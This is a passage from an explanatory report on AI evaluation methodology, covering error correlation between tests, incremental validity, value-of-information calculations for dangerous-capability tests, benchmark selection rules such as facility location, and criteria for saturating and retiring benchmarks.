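Independent checks can take a lot of staff time. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified used six engineers per task and required at least 828 individual reviews. Its audit of SWE-bench Pro required 1,430 reviews, in addition to the work of the AI agents. METR needed maintainers of the specific projects, who are scarce. Computing is a further expense, as it was when ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in a second harness.

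The formula can help evaluators decide how to spend a limited budget. Adding one evaluation to k existing ones reduces the error variance by

σ²(1 − r)/(k(k + 1)).

When the error correlation r is 0.5, the second evaluation removes 25% of the original variance, the third 8% and the fourth 4%, so most of the benefit comes from the first extra evaluation. In the rerun example, where r was 0.64, a second run would remove 18%. A new set of questions with an r of 0.2 would remove 40%, so it would be worth paying roughly twice as much for it as for the rerun.

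The benefit also depends on whether a second result could change a decision. Suppose a company adds safeguards to any model that scores above 50%, and the score has a standard error of 5 points. A second test could easily change the decision for a model that scores 53%, but probably not for one that scores 80%. This reasoning assumes that the standard error is accurate, though. A standard error calculated from repeated runs doesn't account for faulty questions, which seem to have changed some FrontierMath scores by far more than 5 points.

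Sharing evaluators can also create a common point of failure. If several developers hire the same contractor, one mistake in its procedures could affect all their tests, even if each developer has paid for its own.

A simple average of overlapping tests can give the shared subject too much weight, as happened with the pointing tests in the physical AI benchmarks. It can also waste some of the benefit of an independent test. Suppose tests A, B and C measure the same ability, each with error variance σ². A's and B's errors correlate at 0.9, and C's errors are unrelated to either. Averaging all three gives an error variance of (3 + 2 × 0.9)σ²/9, or about 0.53σ². Averaging A and B first, then averaging the result with C, gives (0.95 + 1)σ²/4, or about 0.49σ².

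Averaging in an unreliable second test can make the result less accurate than the first test alone. If the first test has error variance σ², the second has 4σ², and their errors are unrelated, their simple average has an error variance of (σ² + 4σ²)/4, or 1.25σ². Evaluators would do better to give the noisier test less weight or use only the first test.

Some overlapping results shouldn't be averaged. If a coding model passes the automatic tests on 60% of tasks but maintainers would accept its code on only 30%, an average of 45% describes neither result. A software company choosing a model needs both figures, because the gap indicates how much passing code its programmers may still have to fix.

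## What must a new evaluation show to add information?

A new evaluation adds information if its results improve a decision or prediction that people would otherwise base on existing evaluations. Six criteria help to establish this. It makes sense to check them in roughly this order, because the early ones cost the least:

1. The creators state which decision the evaluation should inform and which construct it should measure.
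2. Existing evaluations leave a gap.
3. The scores are reliable, and leading models have room to improve.
4. The evaluation agrees with other measures of the same construct, and agrees less with measures of other constructs.
5. Adding it to the existing suite improves predictions of a real outcome.
6. Its value exceeds its cost.

Evaluation developers often skip these checks. Navasardyan and Davtyan point out that teams introducing benchmarks of physical understanding assume each one measures something new, but don't test that assumption.

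### A decision, a construct and a gap

The right test depends on the decision it informs. A company choosing between two coding models needs a test that separates good models from slightly better ones. A government that wants to know whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon needs a test that is accurate near the dangerous level of capability, even if it ranks weaker models badly.

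A vague construct makes every later check harder. To compare 56 benchmarks, Desai and colleagues had to take a short phrase from each benchmark's paper and group similar phrases. The SG-Bench paper describes "safety discrimination capabilities" and the Aegis paper a "content safety dataset", so Desai and colleagues put both under "safety detection". If two such benchmarks disagree, one may be faulty, or their creators may have meant to measure different things. A definition written in advance helps to tell these cases apart.

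*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) calls for not only a definition but also a nomological network, which is a theory of how constructs relate to one another and to test scores. For example, a theory might predict that reasoning correlates strongly with working memory but only weakly with social intelligence. If a model does extremely well on reasoning and very badly on working memory, either the theory or one of the tests needs revising.

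A test of a new subject may add little information, because existing tests may already predict its results. In *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, Smola (2026) held out one group of related benchmarks at a time and predicted its scores from five of the remaining benchmarks, chosen without using the held-out scores. For groups of MMLU subjects, the five explained 90% of the variation, so another subject of the same kind would hardly affect a ranking. For groups within a collection of 114 benchmarks from nine leaderboards, they explained only 28%, about the same as five benchmarks chosen at random. A new kind of test could therefore add much more information to the second collection.

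Some overlap with existing tests is still desirable. Zhang and colleagues argue that a benchmark for a particular field should cover the field's core skills, even if other benchmarks do too. They used 37 models to compare four benchmarks of mathematics problems with images, and MathVista agreed least with the others. It may cover mathematics that the others leave out, or its scores may partly reflect something that isn't mathematics.

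### How much of an unpredictable score is noise?

Low predictability is easy to mistake for new information. If a test's scores have a variance of 1, that variance consists of three parts: what the existing suite predicts (R²), what is reliable but unpredictable, and noise. Reliability is the total without the noise. If the noise is unrelated to the suite's scores, the suite can't predict any of it, so

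unique reliable variance = reliability − R².

Two imaginary tests show why this matters:

| | Reliability | R² from the existing suite | Unpredicted variance | Noise | Unique reliable variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Test B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

Test A adds twice as much new information as test B. Test B has three times as much unpredicted variance, but nearly all of it is noise.

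The same calculation roughly shows how much noise contributed to RealWorldQA's low R² among the physical AI benchmarks. Navasardyan and Davtyan report each benchmark's number of questions and the average and spread of its scores, which is enough to estimate the noise from a limited number of questions. RealWorldQA's average score of 68% on 765 questions has a standard error of about 1.7 points, or a variance of 2.8. The models' scores have a variance of 81, so this noise accounts for only about 4% of the total.

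| Benchmark | Questions | Estimated reliability | R² from the other 11 | Unique reliable variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealWorldQA | 765 | 0.96 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| SAT (spatial aptitude) | 150 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Where2Place | 100 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.21 |

The small number of questions therefore explains little of RealWorldQA's unpredictability. These reliabilities are probably too high because they ignore other sources of noise, such as developers using different prompts. But reliability would have to fall to about 0.32 for noise to account for all of RealWorldQA's unpredicted variance, which seems unlikely.

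Unique reliable variance isn't always evidence of a new ability. For two tests of exactly the same ability, each with a reliability of 0.8, the formula gives a unique reliable variance of 0.80 − 0.64 = 0.16. The second test adds only a more precise measurement of that ability.

Faults that persist across runs, such as wrong answer keys, can also look like information, because reliability estimated from repeated runs counts the differences they cause between models as signal. Errors shared with the existing suite instead make the new test's unique variance look too small. For example, if the new test uses the same biased AI grader as the suite, the suite's scores can predict some of the new test's errors, which raises R².

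A new evaluation must also leave leading models room to improve. This is why Navasardyan and Davtyan's selection rule multiplies a benchmark's spread by its unpredicted variance instead of adding them, so that high unpredicted variance can't compensate for almost no spread.

### Agreement with the right tests

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to check whether a test measures its intended construct. Researchers measure several constructs with several methods and put the correlations between all the measures in one table. Convergent validity means that different measures of one construct agree. Discriminant validity means that those measures agree with each other more than with measures of other constructs.

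The following invented example uses multiple-choice and written tests of mathematics and honesty. The numbers in brackets are reliabilities.

| | Mathematics, multiple choice | Honesty, multiple choice | Mathematics, written | Honesty, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, multiple choice | (0.90) | | | |
| Honesty, multiple choice | 0.60 | (0.85) | | |
| Mathematics, written | 0.75 | 0.30 | (0.88) | |
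| Honesty, written | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.55 | (0.80) |

*Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025) gives the rules for reading such a table and applies them to ergonomics. Reliabilities should be the highest numbers. Two measures of the same construct should correlate more strongly with each other than either does with measures of a different construct, even measures that use the same method.

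The mathematics tests pass because they correlate at 0.75, which is higher than any correlation between mathematics and honesty. The honesty tests correlate at only 0.35, while each correlates at 0.55 or 0.60 with the mathematics test in the same format. This suggests that the honesty tests' scores depend more on format than on honesty, which the 0.35 alone would not show.

AI benchmarks rarely fit this design, because nobody has built tests of every construct in every format. There is also no universally accepted measure of, say, reasoning to check a new benchmark against. Desai and colleagues therefore compare a benchmark with whole groups of others. They take its average correlation with benchmarks of the construct they suspect it measures and subtract its average correlation with benchmarks of its stated construct. A positive result suggests that the label is wrong, as it did for BBQ,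 the bias test whose scores tracked reasoning.

A benchmark's creators could run this check before publication, but they would also need to consider whether each correlation is positive or negative, which Desai and colleagues ignore. Under their method, a new bias test that ranked models in exactly the reverse order of the established ones would look like a perfect match.

Creators also need a realistic standard for showing that a test measures a distinct capability. A new mathematics test, for example, can reasonably be expected to agree more closely with other mathematics tests than with coding tests, preferably among models of similar general capability. Under the stricter standard in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, theoretically distinct capabilities should be uncorrelated. Few capability benchmarks could meet that standard,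 because stronger models do better on nearly everything.

### Better predictions of a real outcome

Agreement among tests doesn't show that any of them predicts what happens outside testing. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports checks of both agreement and prediction for a new personality questionnaire for language models. To check agreement, the researchers compared models' answers with the same models' answers to a standard human questionnaire. They expected, for example, that models scoring higher on boldness in the new questionnaire would score higher on openness in the human one.

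They also collected 2,500 responses to prompts designed to elicit behaviour and had people rate 300 of them. They treated the human ratings as the main standard because AI graders might share biases with the models they were grading. The models' descriptions of themselves didn't match their behaviour well. With 25 models, though, a correlation has to be about 0.4 or stronger to be clearly different from zero, so the study could have missed a modest relationship.

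A test that does predict an outcome may still add little to the tests already in use. Incremental validity is the improvement in prediction after adding the test to the existing suite:

incremental validity = R²(suite and new test) − R²(suite alone).

Suppose a company wants to predict what share of a model's code its programmers will accept. Its existing suite has a combined score that correlates with this outcome at 0.6, so the suite alone explains 36% of the variation. The company is considering two new tests:

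| | Correlation with the outcome | Correlation with the suite | R² with the suite and the test | Incremental validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test C | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| Test D | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.12 |

Test C is the better predictor by itself, but the suite already predicts most of what Test C predicts. Test D adds about nine times as much as Test C (0.117 against 0.0125 before rounding).

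The company should measure this improvement on models that it didn't use to fit the prediction. It also needs an outcome worth predicting, which is often the hardest part. METR's study measured a good example, whether maintainers would accept the code, but it required experts to review hundreds of solutions. Evaluators can't wait for enough cases of rare harms, such as a successful attack with a biological weapon, so they have to use expert judgement or controlled experiments instead.

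### Could the result change a decision?

The value of information is the expected benefit of making a decision with a test result rather than without it. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model has a dangerous capability, and its policy requires extra safeguards whenever that chance is above 10%. Without further testing, the developer has to add them.

The developer is considering a test with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.8. Sensitivity is the share of models with the capability that the test flags, and specificity is the share of models without it that the test clears. Assume too that the test's errors are unrelated to those in the earlier evidence. Out of 1,000 models like this one, we would expect:

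| | Test positive | Test negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the capability | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Lacks the capability | 160 | 640 | 800 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The risk is 140/300, or about 47%, after a positive result and 60/700, or about 8.6%, after a negative one. The developer could therefore release the model without the extra safeguards if the result were negative.

If the test's sensitivity were only 0.5, a negative result would leave the risk at 100/740, or 13.5%. The developer would need the safeguards whatever the result, so the test couldn't change this decision. It might still help with another decision, such as which safeguards to use. If two such tests had unrelated errors and both came back negative, the risk would fall to 8.9%, which could change the decision about whether safeguards are needed.

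This result depends heavily on the independence assumption. The developer's 20% estimate already reflects earlier tests. If the new test tends to miss the same models as those tests did, it will catch fewer of the dangerous models that remain. With a sensitivity of 0.4 among those models, a negative result would lower the risk only to 15.8%. An evaluator who used the published sensitivity of 0.7 would wrongly conclude that the model was below the threshold.

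Even a test that can change a decision may not be worth much. A threshold of 10% makes sense if missing a dangerous model costs nine times as much as adding safeguards to a harmless one. Let the cost of unnecessary safeguards be 1, and the cost of a missed dangerous model 9:

- Without the test, the developer always adds safeguards. They are unnecessary 80% of the time, for an expected cost of 0.80.
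- With the test, the developer adds unnecessary safeguards 16% of the time and misses a dangerous model 6% of the time. The expected cost is 0.16 + 0.06 × 9 = 0.70.

The test is therefore worth 0.10 times the cost of unnecessary safeguards. If those safeguards would cost the developer $10 million, it should pay at most $1 million for the test. Raising the sensitivity to 0.9 would make the test worth $4.6 million, because the developer would miss a dangerous model only 2% of the time. The improvement would add $3.6 million, far more than the original test is worth.

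In practice, evaluators seldom know a test's sensitivity to a dangerous capability, because few models are known to have it. The harm from missing a dangerous model also falls mostly on people outside the developer, so a developer that counted only its own losses would undervalue the test. The calculation can still show how accurate a test would have to be. In this example, with a specificity of 0.8, a negative result can bring the risk below 10% only if the sensitivity is above about 0.64.

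### Choosing a suite

Evaluators who can't run every benchmark have to judge them as a group. One approach is to run a few and predict the scores on the rest. Smola predicts them with linear regression, based on correlations in the scores of models already tested, and selects the benchmarks to run using a rule that adds one at a time.

Two possible rules for choosing benchmarks come from research on where to place sensors, such as thermometers in a building. An entropy rule picks benchmarks whose scores are jointly as uncertain as possible. When choosing two benchmarks with standardised scores, it favours the pair with the weakest correlation r, because that pair has the highest value of 1 − r². A mutual-information rule picks the benchmarks whose scores are most informative about scores on the remaining benchmarks.

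Smola uses a small imaginary suite to show how both can go wrong. It contains three nearly identical chemistry tests, two tests weakly related to chemistry, a slightly noisy average of those two, and a test that correlates with none of the others.

- **Entropy** picks a chemistry test and then the outlier. The outlier is the hardest test to predict, but it can't help predict any other test.
- **Mutual information** picks the average first, because the other tests together predict it best. Its third pick is a second chemistry test, which adds almost nothing to the first.
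- **A rule based on coverage** picks a chemistry test and then the average. These two represent six of the seven tests.

Mutual information has this problem because it is symmetric, so a benchmark scores as highly for being easy to predict from others as for predicting them. It also measures proportional reductions in uncertainty, so halving a tiny uncertainty counts as much as halving a large one.

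The same thing happened with real scores. In the collection of 114 benchmarks, the first one selected using mutual information was usually the overall score on Arena-Hard-Auto, a chat benchmark. That score explained only 17% of the variation in the other benchmarks, although they appeared to explain 95% of its variation. Scores on MMLU's astronomy questions explained 53% of the variation in the other benchmarks.

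Selecting benchmarks by entropy can favor faulty tests. Smola simulated contamination by raising the scores of 30% of models on one benchmark by a fifth of its range. In a collection of tests for text-embedding models (which turn text into lists of numbers), the contaminated benchmark was among the first five selected by entropy 90% of the time, because the inflated scores had made it harder to predict. Neither of the coverage rules Smola tested ever selected it that early.

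One of those coverage rules, "explained variance", chooses the benchmarks that together predict the most variation across the collection. The simpler "facility location" rule scores a selection by adding up each benchmark's highest positive correlation with any selected benchmark. Suppose tests A and B correlate at 0.9 and neither correlates with C. Selecting A and C scores 1 + 0.9 + 1 = 2.9, while selecting A and B scores 1 + 1 + 0 = 2.

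The table shows how well models' scores on five benchmarks predicted their other scores, measured by R² on models that weren't used to derive the rules. MTEB is the collection of text-embedding tests. BenchPress contains scores of 83 models on 49 benchmarks, taken from papers and developers' reports.

| Rule | MMLU subjects | MTEB | 114 pooled benchmarks | BenchPress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facility location | 0.919 | 0.767 | 0.614 | 0.053 |
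| Explained variance | 0.920 | 0.790 | 0.593 | −0.085 |
| Mutual information | 0.906 | 0.767 | 0.465 | −0.059 |
| Entropy | 0.913 | 0.746 | 0.503 | −0.300 |
| Random choice | 0.890 | 0.744 | 0.563 | 0.120 |

Smola now recommends facility location, which was never significantly worse than entropy, mutual information or random choice across 11 collections. An earlier version of the paper and Smola's blog post *You don't need all the benchmarks* recommended mutual information, but Smola has withdrawn that advice. Mutual information had seemed better than entropy for very small suites only because rounding errors in the software broke a tie among all benchmarks for entropy's first pick.

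The choice of selection rule hardly matters for MMLU subjects, since even five random subjects predict the rest well. On BenchPress, no rule was significantly better than random selection. The estimated correlations implied an R² of 0.756, but the actual predictions were worse than guessing the average. Of the collections, BenchPress is most like the patchy scores that developers publish, so selecting evaluations based on those scores may be no better than selecting them at random.

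Accounting for the number of questions in each subject can matter more than the choice of selection rule. MMLU subjects range from 100 to 1,534 questions. With a limit of 1% of all the questions, facility location reached an R² of 0.836 when it took subject size into account and 0.373 when it didn't. Random selection reached 0.707.

Coverage is the right goal for someone who wants to predict scores on benchmarks they haven't run, but it can be wrong for a safety suite. The outlier in Smola's example can't be used to predict other scores or be predicted from them, so if it tests for a dangerous capability, the only way to learn the result is to run it. Smola suggests starting with any mandatory benchmarks, choosing the others around them, and occasionally running the full set. Otherwise, developers who saw only a small fixed suite could end up optimising for it.

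A selection can also go out of date. Benchmarks chosen with facility location using older models predicted newer models' scores about as well as any alternative. But this evidence comes from single comparisons in a few collections, and Smola doesn't know how quickly a selection loses its value. Sha and Zhao suggest calculating effective dimensionality while building a suite, as a quick check for redundancy.

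### When to retire an old benchmark

Evaluators can apply much the same criteria to benchmarks they already use. A benchmark is a candidate for retirement when it no longer separates the models of interest, when its scores no longer mean what they once did, or when no result on it could change a decision.

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied the loss of separation between models on 60 language benchmarks. They distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable but not close to the highest achievable score. A better model might still score measurably higher than the others on a stagnated benchmark, so retiring it could be a mistake.

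Their saturation index uses the gap between the best and fifth-best models:

index = e^(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth score)/standard error of the gap.

R here is unrelated to the R² that measures predictability. The index is 1 if the models are tied and approaches 0 as the gap grows. For 29 of the 60 benchmarks, it was at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues call high.

That count depends heavily on how they calculate the standard error. They replace the number of questions with its square root to stop very large benchmarks from dominating. Suppose a benchmark has 400 questions, the best model scores 95% and the fifth scores 92%. Treating the 400 questions as 20 gives a standard error of 7.8 points and a high index of 0.86, while using all 400 gives a standard error of 1.7 points and a low index of 0.05.

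When Akhtar and colleagues calculated the index with the full number of questions, the benchmarks stayed in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.92. But only 18.3% kept the same rating on the five-level scale from very low to very high. The index is therefore better for deciding which benchmarks to review first than for deciding which to drop. It also doesn't measure the distance to a perfect score, so a benchmark can look saturated even when every leading model scores only 5%.

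The study found that 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but the trend with age wasn't statistically significant. Larger benchmarks had lower saturation, partly because the formula depends on the standard error, which shrinks as the number of questions grows. Private benchmarks were no less saturated than public ones, but only four of the 60 were private, so this is weak evidence that secrecy doesn't help.

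When a valid benchmark saturates, the near-perfect scores may mean that models have mastered the task. A developer can keep running it to check that a new version hasn't got worse, and can still use it to compare small, cheap models. It should be dropped only from comparisons of leading models.

*Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis et al., 2025) lists other reasons to retire a benchmark, including contamination, wrong answers and tasks that no longer matter, and distinguishes between partial and full retirement. If a benchmark has leaked questions or a few wrong answers, evaluators can often repair it and release a new version, as Epoch AI did with FrontierMath. Errors may also be concentrated in one section. One review found errors in 57% of the MMLU virology questions it analysed, but in only about 6.5% of MMLU questions overall, which is a reason to drop the virology section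 before the rest.

Repairing a test doesn't help if its task is wrong for the purpose. For example, tests that hide one fact in a long document measure only whether a model can find that fact. Many real applications require a model to find several facts and reason about them, so San Joaquin and colleagues would normally retire such a test fully for that use.

Popularity is a poor reason to keep a benchmark. The *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) combines scores for how well a benchmark separates models, how far it is from saturation and how widely it is used. Humanity's Last Exam ranks first overall with 0.684, ahead of SWE-Lancer, a coding benchmark, with 0.599. But SWE-Lancer separates models much better (0.998 against 0.661) and is nearly as far from saturation. Humanity's Last Exam leads because it has 56 recorded uses and SWE-Lancer has three. Wide use makes it easier to compare models,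 but it doesn't correct the many faulty questions that audits have found in the exam.

Developers also have little reason to retire a benchmark on which their models score well. San Joaquin and colleagues therefore propose that governments or industry panels publish lists of retired benchmarks. In the EU, the AI Office could do this for tests of dangerous capabilities. Each entry would give the reasons for the decision, a replacement benchmark and guidance on interpreting old scores. A benchmark's creators could appeal the decision.

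They also recommend that creators plan a benchmark's retirement when they design it, including how they will archive it and who will answer questions about it. Creators could also decide in advance what would trigger retirement, such as the top five models' scores becoming indistinguishable. Running the old and new benchmarks on the same models for a while would let readers connect the two sets of scores.
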